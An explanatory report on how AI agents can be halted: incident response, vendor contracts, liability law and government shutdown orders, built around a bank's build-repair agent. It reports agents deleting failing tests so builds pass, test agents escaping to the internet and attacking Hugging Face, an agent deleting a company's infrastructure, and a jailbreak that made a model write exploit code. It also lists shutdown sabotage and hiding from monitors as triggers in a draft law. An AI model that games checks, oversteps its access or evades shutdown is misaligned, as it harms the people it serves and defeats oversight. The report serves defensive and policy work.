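Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. It first tried leading commercial models, but the requests were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face's staff access to its models under a programme for trusted defenders.

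Hugging Face advises other companies to have a self-hosted model ready before an incident. The bank could also use such a model to read the logs if it had to suspend all use of Claude because of the deleted tests.

### Repair and restart

The bank can restore the deleted tests from Git without help. PocketOS needed its infrastructure operator's help to recover, and the worst part of the wait was not knowing whether recovery was possible. Crane wants infrastructure companies to publish commitments on recovery times, which a customer could sensibly ask for before signing a contract.

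Abdelwahab advises designers to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". A 48-hour delay on deletions protects a customer even if nobody halts the agent, so it helps most with damage that takes only seconds. But the delay covers only deletions. An agent that overwrote every booking with a wrong date would do similar damage, so the customer would still need a separate backup.

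The agent that caused the damage shouldn't repair it. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. The build-repair agent might "restore" the tests by writing new ones that always pass.

OpenAI's experience in early July shows the danger of restarting too soon. Its staff closed the route the agents had used, removed the shared credentials and rebuilt the affected service, but they didn't address why the agents had attacked it. When they resumed testing on 7 July, the models still had the same tendencies, and some couldn't solve their tasks honestly. Just after midnight, agents reached the internet again by a different route.

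OpenAI was much more careful the second time. It decides separately whether to resume each kind of work, and it didn't automatically clear even its less risky cybersecurity tests. In late August, its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold. OpenAI is also specifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

At the bank, the team waiting for its builds shouldn't make that decision alone. Someone from security should have to agree, after checking that:

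- the bank has found the cause, or has limited the agent so that the same behaviour can't do harm;
- every credential the agent could have read has been replaced;
- the changed agent leaves the tests alone when it runs on copies of the builds that went wrong;
- a person will review its first changes in the real repositories.

The bank can't always restart the agent on its own. If Anthropic blocked the account for suspected misuse, or the code host suspended the token, the company that did so has to reverse it. That company will want to know what the bank has fixed, but it can't check most of the answer itself.

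### What official guidance recommends

*Deployment Corrections* (Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, 2023) is an early plan for this kind of incident, written for companies that develop the most capable models. It recommends preparing a range of responses, so that a developer doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and shutting the model down. The developer could block certain users, limit how much they use the model, remove a feature, forbid some uses, or withdraw the model entirely. The recommended process starts with preparation and continues through monitoring, action and recovery.

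Most of these responses depend on the developer controlling access to the model, so they suit agents hosted by their vendor. Customers who run the harness or hold the weights need a similar range of responses, but few have prepared one.

Later work is aimed at a wider audience. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, has published a response framework that covers types of AI incident and how to write a response plan. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the guidance advises organisations to build in security controls from the outset and start with lower-risk tasks. TinyFish quotes the agencies as telling organisations to put "resilience, reversibility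 and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

The guidance is voluntary, but the PocketOS incident illustrates why reversibility is on that list. If Railway could have easily reversed the deletion, the rental firms would have lost a few minutes.

NIST is still deciding what to recommend. It plans to update its existing advice on cybersecurity incidents to cover attacks on AI systems, and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction. Those recommendations would cover models that cheat on their tasks, as an agent does when it deletes failing tests. But NIST intends to concentrate on harm to national security and public safety, so the recommendations may be of little help to a bank with forty damaged repositories.

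### Who must report to whom

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A customer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

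Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The provider can still switch the system off, but releasing a new version before informing the authorities might break the rule.

These duties don't apply yet because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law regulates. However, Article 55 already requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

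Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models (those trained with very large amounts of computing power) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law does not require customers to report incidents, though members of the public can.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
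| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Not in practice, until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Maker of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Yes, since August 2025 |
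| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yes |
| California SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer of a frontier model | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours | Yes |

California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face incident injured nobody, so whether SB 53 required a report probably depends on the deception category. The PocketOS deletion clearly falls outside that category.

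The build-repair agent wouldn't trigger any of these AI laws either, but a European bank would still have older reporting duties that apply whatever caused the damage. If the agent exposed personal data, the bank would normally have 72 hours to tell its data protection authority. If the faulty code disrupted payments badly enough, the bank would also have to tell its financial supervisor no later than 24 hours after discovering the problem. It couldn't wait for Anthropic to finish investigating, so it would have to base its first report on whatever the engineer had preserved that night.

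## What contracts and liability law say about halting an agent

The bank's engineer might call Anthropic for help while the agent is still deleting tests. Whether Anthropic has to step in depends mostly on the contract, as does whether it may stop the agent against the bank's wishes.

### The right to halt and the ability to halt

A company has the right to halt an agent if a contract or the law allows it to, and the ability if it has a working technical way to do so. Many companies have one without the other. The table gives a real example of each combination.

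| | Able to halt | Unable to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Has the right | Anthropic, when a customer on its own platform breaks its usage policy | The licensors of Stable Diffusion, when somebody misuses a downloaded copy |
| Lacks the right | Probably Anthropic, when an agent on its platform damages only the customer's own files | Alibaba, over a downloaded copy of Qwen3 |

In April 2026, Anthropic used both its right and its ability to cut off a customer's access. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that a company lost all of its more than 60 accounts at once and could appeal only through an online form. Anthropic later restored the accounts. The only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system.

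Stable Diffusion is an image generator whose weights anyone can download. Under its 2022 licence, the licensors may restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if someone breaks its terms, and may update the model electronically. But they have no connection to downloaded copies, so they can't do either. Google reserved a similar right over its early Gemma models, which customers also download.

The third case applies to the bank. Anthropic can end any session it hosts, but its *Commercial Terms of Service* list the grounds for suspending a customer, and damage to the customer's own files isn't one of them. If the bank asked for help, Anthropic could act on the bank's consent. If Anthropic couldn't reach anyone at the bank, it would need another ground, such as a breach of its usage policy. In practice it might stop the agent anyway, because it doesn't guarantee uninterrupted service and the bank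 would struggle to win damages for a well-meant stop.

Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that gives users a permanent, irrevocable right to copy and run the model. Some harnesses come with the same right. Cloudways, which hosts the open-source agent programs OpenClaw and Hermes, tells customers that it doesn't control either project's software, though it could still turn off its own servers.

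Two companies can both have the right to suspend a customer's service even if only one of them is able to do it. AWS hosts Claude on Bedrock, but according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller, and customers accept a version of Anthropic's terms with the same suspension clause. According to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, its technology gives it no access to a customer's Bedrock instance. To suspend the bank on Bedrock, Anthropic would presumably have to ask AWS.

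### What the current terms allow

A large bank can usually negotiate changes to the published terms. For OpenAI, the table combines the services agreement of May 2025, which OpenAI replaced in January 2026, with its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a computer-generated summary of the January agreement, lists the same three main grounds for suspension. The AWS row comes from AWS's customer agreement (2026), updated in June, and its service terms (2026), updated in May.

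The last two rows are for comparison. Oracle's standard contract is a typical licence for software that customers run themselves. Outposts are racks that AWS installs in customers' buildings, and they are close to a subscription for an appliance.

| Terms | Grounds for suspending or ending use | Notice | Updates | Inspection | Duties at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk to its services, breach of its rules, legal bar, large rise in costs, loss of a necessary supplier, unpaid bills | "Reasonable efforts" for a suspension; 30 days to end the contract without a reason | No duty to install | Customer must answer reasonable questions about its identity and use | Customer loses access |
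| OpenAI | Legal requirement, breach, "Security Emergency", unpaid bills | Reasonable efforts, but may suspend first if necessary | No express duty to install | Customer may request OpenAI's audit reports once a year | Customer deletes installed software; OpenAI deletes customer's content within 30 days, with exceptions |
| AWS | Security risk, harm to other customers, possible liability, fraud, breach, unpaid bills, insolvency | Suspension takes effect as soon as AWS gives notice | Customer makes reasonable efforts to meet maintenance requirements | Customer supplies information to show compliance | Customer returns or destroys AWS's material |
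| Meta's Llama licence (weights) | Breach | None required | No duty | None | Customer stops using the model and deletes it |
| Apache 2.0, as used for Qwen3 (weights) | None for the right to copy and run | Not applicable | No duty | None | None |
| Oracle (software on customer's machines) | Breach that the customer doesn't correct | 30 days to correct it | Optional, with paid support | Oracle may audit on 45 days' notice | Customer stops using the software |
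| AWS Outposts (equipment in customer's building) | Breach | Where practicable | Customer must let AWS staff in to maintain the equipment | AWS may inspect it, and may fit tamper monitoring | AWS removes the equipment |

Some vendors negotiate their licences for model weights privately, but Mistral's public research licence gives an idea of what they may contain. If a user breaks its terms, Mistral can end the licence, and the user must stop using the model and permanently delete every copy. Google's 2024 terms for its air-gapped cloud also required deletion, and in both cases the vendor relies on the customer to do it.

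#### Grounds for suspension

The three AI and cloud vendors can suspend a customer to protect themselves, their other customers or outsiders, but none has a clear right to do so to protect the customer from its own agent.

OpenAI's definition of a Security Emergency comes closest. It covers use that could reasonably create a security risk or a "credible risk of harm" to OpenAI, its services or a third party. Deleted tests harm only the bank at first. OpenAI would have a better case for stepping in once faulty code reached the bank's customers, but by then the agent might have finished.

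Other companies' disputes can also stop the agent. Anthropic may suspend a customer if a supplier cuts Anthropic off. AWS may end its agreement with a customer immediately if it loses a partner whose technology it uses. AWS normally promises 12 months' notice before discontinuing an important feature, but not when it must respond to an emergency, a legal requirement or an intellectual property claim.

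AWS may withdraw a customer's access to a preview product at any time, and it advises customers not to process sensitive data with one unless AWS tells them otherwise. Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock is in preview, so a bank that moved its build-repair agent there in December could lose access to the service without the usual year's warning.

#### Updates and inspection

A vendor that hosts its own software installs updates itself, so it doesn't need a clause requiring customers to install them. Such a clause matters when customers run the software. OpenAI's terms for software installed on customers' own systems require customers to follow the documentation and forbid them from modifying the software, but do not expressly require them to install fixes. Stable Diffusion's licence asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but the licensors had no way to know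 who was running an old one.

Software firms have traditionally inspected customers to count copies and find unpaid use, while AI vendors ask what the customer is doing with the product. Anthropic's terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their use, which could help Anthropic work out whether a strange agent was an attack. The terms don't give the bank a matching right to inspect Anthropic's stop controls. OpenAI will share an independent auditor's report on its security once a year, but a general report may not cover whether a stop command reaches every tool call.

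#### Duties at the end of the contract

When a contract with a hosted vendor ends, the vendor can close the account, which stops inference. The contract needs a separate clause to cover software on the customer's machines. OpenAI can end the licence for its installed software by written notice, and the terms list no grounds that it has to prove. The customer must then delete every copy. The software may be of little use by then anyway, because the licence permits its use only with OpenAI's services.

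OpenAI's terms make an exception for open-source components, for which the customer keeps whatever rights the licence gives. OpenAI publishes the code of its Codex harness, so a customer who loses access to OpenAI's model when the contract ends might be able to keep the agent running by using the harness with another company's model.

#### Emergency help

None of these standard terms commits anyone to stopping the bank's agent within a fixed time. Anthropic and OpenAI undertake to restore a suspended service when the problem is solved, but a customer that wants its agent stopped has to use the vendor's ordinary controls or its support desk. Outposts customers have to buy one of AWS's higher support plans, so they have support staff to call.

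The bank could ask for a clause that fills this gap. For example, Anthropic might agree to stop a named session within 15 minutes of a verified request, preserve its records, and not restart it without written approval from the bank. The clause should name the people at the bank who can make the request, since an attacker might otherwise make one to shut down working agents. It should also let the bank test the procedure twice a year.

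### Which clauses are new

AI vendors wrote much of this language by combining terms from two older kinds of contract. Software licences have long let a vendor end the deal over an unpaid bill or an uncorrected breach, and required the customer to stop using the product afterwards. Web hosting and cloud contracts added the right to suspend a customer immediately if its use threatened the network.

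OpenAI's terms now make customers responsible for the actions that OpenAI's agents take on their behalf, and require customers to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". This clause has no close precedent. It appears in a section of the terms covering "dots and related agentic features", so customers of the Agents API would need to ask whether it also applies to them. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the new clause on 30 September.

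An ordinary licence makes the customer responsible for what its staff do with the software. OpenAI's clause requires the customer to watch software that chooses its own next step. A bank that left the build-repair agent unattended all night might have broken the clause even if it followed all of OpenAI's technical instructions.

Anthropic's right to keep and review the prompts sent to its most capable models is another new kind of contract term. Oracle's auditors might ask how many people use a database, but they wouldn't expect to read its queries.

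Anthropic also restricts some models and features to customers it has approved, and it can suspend that access separately to remove a dangerous ability without closing the customer's whole account. If the bank had approval for a model with fewer cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic could withdraw that model. Any agent that depended on it would stop, but the bank's other agents could keep running.

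### Permission and obligation

Almost all of the vendors' powers to halt an agent are discretionary. Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS "may" suspend a customer, but their contracts don't require them to, however dangerous the agent is.

Customers have some duties to stop, but these depend on a breach or a legal claim. AWS requires customers to suspend an end user immediately if they learn of a violation by that user. AWS defines an end user as an individual or entity, so the build-repair agent probably isn't one. The rule would apply more clearly to an employee who used the agent to attack another company.

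Cohere's terms for models on Bedrock go further. If a user breaks the agreement, the customer must notify Cohere immediately and follow its instructions, which may include cutting off that user. Cohere can therefore get a halt without technical access, as long as the customer complies. Again, an agent's mistake alone wouldn't trigger the clause.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires the customer to promptly follow reasonable instructions to replace, modify or stop using its service if OpenAI expects a claim that the service infringes somebody's intellectual property rights. The agreement has no equivalent duty for an agent that is destroying data. Vendors have dealt with infringement claims for decades and know what they cost, which may be why the infringement clause is more definite.

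The eight-hour deadline that Anthropic reportedly sets for self-hosting customers would be an exception, if the report is right, because it would oblige them to act on a safety risk even without a breach. Anthropic could enforce this duty by refusing to answer the agent's model requests, but only if the customer used Anthropic as its model provider.

### Who pays for a late or mistaken halt

The standard terms give vendors little financial reason to halt an agent quickly. Suppose the bank pays Anthropic £300,000 a year and the deleted tests cost the bank £2 million. Even if the bank proved that Anthropic had broken the contract, it could recover at most £300,000, because the terms limit Anthropic's liability to the previous 12 months' fees. They also exclude lost profits and lost data, which might be most of the bank's claim.

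The limit is much lower for beta services. Anthropic caps its liability for these, which include Claude Managed Agents and self-hosted sandboxes, at $1,000 or the previous year's fees, whichever is less. OpenAI accepted no liability for beta services under its May 2025 agreement, and its Agents API is in public beta. A bank that ran its build-repair agent on one of these products would bear nearly all the financial risk itself.

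A mistaken halt also costs the vendor little. Anthropic, for example, accepts no liability for the consequences of suspending a customer. A customer that disputes a suspension must try to settle informally for 45 days before starting arbitration, although it can ask a court for an urgent order sooner.

The customer has stronger reasons to act quickly. AWS holds customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. It also expects them to cover the cost of most outside claims over their use of its services. Under English and American contract law, a party generally can't recover losses it could reasonably have avoided. If the bank's engineer saw the deletions at two and left the agent running until nine, the bank would have trouble making anyone pay for the losses from those seven hours.

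### When a vendor disables software on its own authority

Electronic self-help means remotely disabling a customer's software to enforce the vendor's rights without first going to court. The best-known case involved Revlon, the cosmetics company, and Logisticon, a small Californian firm that supplied its warehouse software. Revlon was unhappy with the software and withheld payment. In the early hours of 16 October 1990, Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers and disabled the software.

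Revlon reported that two distribution centres couldn't ship goods for about three days, which held up some $20 million of deliveries. It sued Logisticon, accusing it of sabotage. Logisticon compared its action to repossessing goods that a buyer hadn't paid for. The companies settled out of court, so no judge ruled on the dispute.

Other courts have looked at whether the customer agreed to let the vendor disable the software. In 1991 a federal court in Minnesota ruled for a vendor that had deactivated the software of customers who stopped paying, because the contract allowed it. In 1993 an English magistrates' court convicted a software developer under the Computer Misuse Act for locking a client's program in a payment dispute when the client had never agreed to a lock.

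#### Section 816 of UCITA

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) was a model law for software contracts, which American states could choose to adopt. Its drafters approved it in 1999, and section 816 set conditions for electronic self-help:

- The customer had to agree separately to a term that allowed it.
- The vendor had to give 15 days' notice, describe the alleged breach and name a person the customer could contact.
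- The vendor couldn't go ahead if it had reason to know that this would seriously harm public health or safety, or gravely harm the public interest in a way that affected outsiders.
- A customer could claim damages if the vendor used self-help wrongly.

A fifteen-day wait would be useless for stopping a dangerous agent. At 15 actions a minute, the build-repair agent could take 324,000 more actions in that time. But the drafters were thinking of vendors like Logisticon, which wanted money and could wait for it.

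Only Virginia and Maryland adopted UCITA, both in 2000. Consumer groups, libraries and many large software customers opposed it, and several states, including Iowa and North Carolina, passed laws to protect their residents from contracts that relied on it. In 2002 the drafters changed section 816 to ban electronic self-help altogether. They stopped promoting the law the next year.

#### The position now

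Most American states have no statute specifically on electronic self-help, so the contract matters most. A vendor that disables software on a customer's computer without permission also risks breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which prohibits intentional damage without authorisation. The Computer Misuse Act creates a similar risk in the UK.

These laws are much less of a problem for a vendor that hosts its own agent. It can stop answering requests without touching the customer's computer, and its suspension clause normally permits this. This is one reason self-help has become ordinary. Anthropic, for example, can close an account without having to break into a working system at night, as Logisticon did.

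UCITA treated a program that stopped on an agreed expiry date differently from a vendor that intervened after a breach, because the customer had accepted the date in advance. By that reasoning, a vendor faces little legal risk if its model, running on the customer's machines, shuts down when an agreed lease expires. A vendor that refused to renew the lease mid-term to gain leverage in a billing dispute would be more like Logisticon.

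A vendor that can stop its agent through a heartbeat or key-release system should have the customer explicitly agree to that power. The contract should state when the vendor may use it and how much warning it will give. It could require 30 days' notice for an unpaid bill and none for an agent that is attacking other companies. Without that distinction, the vendor might hesitate in an emergency or shut down a customer's agent without warning over an unpaid bill.

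### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so Anthropic's $1,000 limit doesn't apply to someone an agent injures. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable to such people for defective products, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI systems and software used over the internet, so the vendor of a hosted agent can count as a manufacturer.

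The directive lets individuals claim for death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work, so the bank couldn't claim for its deleted tests. But if a photo storage company used a similar agent, and a defect in the agent led it to delete thousands of families' pictures along with the backups, those families might have a claim against the agent's vendor that no contract could exclude.

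#### Control through updates

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive keeps this defence except for some defects within the manufacturer's control, including those caused by software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety.

Under the directive, a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, either itself or through another company, even if it can't install them. A vendor that publishes new versions of a self-hosted agent would therefore seem to have control over it, even without access to the customer's server. According to the directive's introductory text, however, a manufacturer isn't responsible for a missing update that it supplied but the owner didn't install.

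The vendor's liability for the photo company's lost pictures would depend partly on who installs the updates. If the vendor hosts the agent and leaves a known defect in place, it has no good excuse. If the photo company runs the agent and ignored a fix that would have saved the pictures, the vendor can cite that in its defense. The vendor would still be liable if the defect was in the original product and caused the damage before any fix existed.

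#### Keeping or giving up the switch

Under the directive, a vendor that gives up control is no longer responsible for defects that appear later. But control depends on updates, so a vendor that removed its remote stop switch and kept publishing new versions would have the same liability as before, with one less way to limit the damage.

The vendor would lose control in the legal sense only if it stopped supplying updates altogether. Few customers would buy an agent on those terms. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also rule this out for most software products sold in the EU, because it requires vendors to supply security updates. The vendor would also remain liable for any defect already in the product when it gave up control. A tendency to delete things is likely to be such a defect, since it comes from training.

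For a vendor that has to supply updates anyway, keeping a shutdown switch looks cheaper than going without one. If the vendor discovers that its agent deletes photographs, stopping the agent sooner means fewer families to compensate. The switch also creates some risk, because a mistaken shutdown could injure somebody, for example if a hospital depended on the agent. A vendor that had a switch and didn't use it might also find it harder to defend an ordinary negligence claim.

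The incentive to add a stop switch is weakest for open weights. The directive excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a model has nothing to gain from adding a switch. A company that sells a product built on that model can be liable for the model's defects, so it would want a way to stop the product. It would have to build the switch into the harness, because the weights can't contain one.

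## When a government orders a shutdown

A government can order a company to stop an agent regardless of what the company's contracts allow. But officials usually have no direct access to the agent, so the order works only if the company that receives it can stop the agent or something it depends on. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent such an order to Anthropic, and within hours customers around the world lost access to its two most advanced models. The large companies that obeyed the order ran those models in their own data centres. The order would have been much harder to carry out if customers had held their own copies of the models.

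### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on 11 and 12 June. The administration tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release and sent the order when that failed, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

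The order was a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to either model. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* relays a Fortune source's claim that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

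Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Similarly, when forty of the bank's agents share one key, the bank can't stop one without stopping the rest.

#### Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Commerce wrote to Anthropic, but customers who used the models through a cloud company also lost access. AWS told customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions, according to the copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Anthropic may have been unable to cut off Bedrock customers without AWS's help.

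GitHub, which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable 5 the same day in every version of its coding assistant, Copilot (GitHub, 2026). There is less evidence about Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. On 30 June Anthropic promised to "re-enable access" on both, which confirms that access had ended but not when. Virtualization Review's *As Fable Mythos Flounder from Feds Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) notes that Microsoft runs Foundry's inference in its own cloud, so Microsoft may also have had to block the models itself.

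The table shows when customers could read about the change, but the models may have stopped responding earlier. The times come from the AWS notice and from status notices copied by two monitoring services, in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) and *Netlify incident* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the letter |
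|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 21:21 | Anthropic receives the letter | |
| 13 June, 00:50 | Anthropic's status page reports the suspension | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| 13 June, 01:26 | AWS reports Anthropic's request | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| 13 June, 03:04 | Notion, which makes note-taking software, reports that it has disabled Fable 5 | 5 hours 43 minutes |
| 13 June, 08:25 | Netlify, which hosts websites, reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing | 11 hours 4 minutes |

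Although four hours is fast for withdrawing a product worldwide, it is a long time to leave an agent running. If the build-repair agent had used Fable 5 on Bedrock until AWS posted its notice, it could have taken 3,675 actions after the letter arrived (245 minutes at 15 actions a minute).

Losing the model also didn't necessarily stop the agent. Notion switched its customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 so they could keep working. This was consistent with the order, because Commerce had objected to two models, not to any agent. But if a government ordered a particular agent to be stopped, an automatic switch to another model could keep it running despite the order.

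#### What stayed in service

Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview, an earlier model, to roughly 200 organisations, and some of them kept access. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* relays a Bloomberg report that Cisco and Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, still had it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join the programme but learned it would no longer get access.

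Parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). It isn't clear whether other parts kept it. One of Defense One's sources said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. There is no public evidence that a copy of either model was running on a customer's own machines, so the order doesn't seem to have tested what would happen to such a copy.

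On 26 June, Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after about 19 days. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that Fable 5 was working on Bedrock that day.

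#### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export law usually covers goods, software and technical information that a company sends abroad or gives to a foreigner. Commerce applied that law to foreigners who sent prompts to a model and read the answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests Commerce may not have that power now.

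Commerce could argue that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, partly because the user never sees the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

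The law is clearer about weights. Giving them to a foreign national probably counts as releasing technology, so Commerce could stop a vendor from sending weights to a bank in London more easily than it could stop the vendor from answering that bank's prompts. Once the weights had arrived, however, the vendor could not take them back. Weights that anyone can download may be outside these controls altogether, because the rules exempt software that is widely available.

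### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a shutdown power specifically for AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu's office has posted a draft of the text dated 13 July.

#### Who is covered and what they must be able to do

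The bill applies to a company that operates a covered AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google probably qualify, but the bank doesn't, because it uses the model without selling access to it.

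Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through CISA, its cybersecurity agency. It would have to consider requiring milder measures too, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Companies would also have to report incidents within 15 days.

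#### What can trigger an order

Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes a power over AI systems that officials deem to "cause catastrophic harm". The draft goes further and lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
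- the system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The draft's examples of the last category are serious, such as a model disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or obtaining its own weights without permission, but the definition has no minimum level of damage. The deleted tests might qualify, because the bank wanted working software and the agent aimed to make the tests pass. A lawyer could reply that the agent was pursuing the bank's goal by a bad method. Officials would be unlikely to act over forty damaged repositories, but the definition gives them a lot of discretion.

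The draft excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could answer that the agents had left the test environment. The draft came eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why it doesn't address this case more clearly.

Under the bill, officials could issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". A newly discovered way around a model's safeguards isn't one of the listed incidents, so the bill alone wouldn't have authorised the June order. It also wouldn't stop Commerce from using export controls again.

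#### Who gives the order, and how a company can appeal

The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order, acting through CISA's director and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The required action would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights and telemetry, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

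The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days. The bill gives customers no appeal of their own.

#### Where the bill stands

The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, shows that members of both parties had signed on by 5 October and lists no roll-call votes. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it in the session after the November elections. If Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

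### What an order under the bill could reach

The bill regulates companies that offer powerful models to others. Its effect on an agent would depend on how much of the agent those companies ran. The table applies to models expensive enough for the bill to cover.

| Arrangement | Who would receive the order | What that company could stop | What might continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the vendor | Vendor | The whole agent | Jobs the agent had started on other systems |
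| Customer's sandbox, vendor's harness | Vendor | Inference and the harness | Commands already running in the sandbox |
| Customer's harness, provider's model | Vendor or cloud company | Inference | The harness, perhaps with another company's model |
| Cloud company's machines in the customer's building | Probably AWS; perhaps the model's maker | Inference, if AWS acts | A harness and sandbox that the customer runs |
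| Air-gapped | Vendor, if the bill applies there | New versions | The installed model, until someone inside stops it |
| Weights held by the customer | The model's maker, if it also sells a hosted service | Its own service and its own downloads | Every copy that customers already have |

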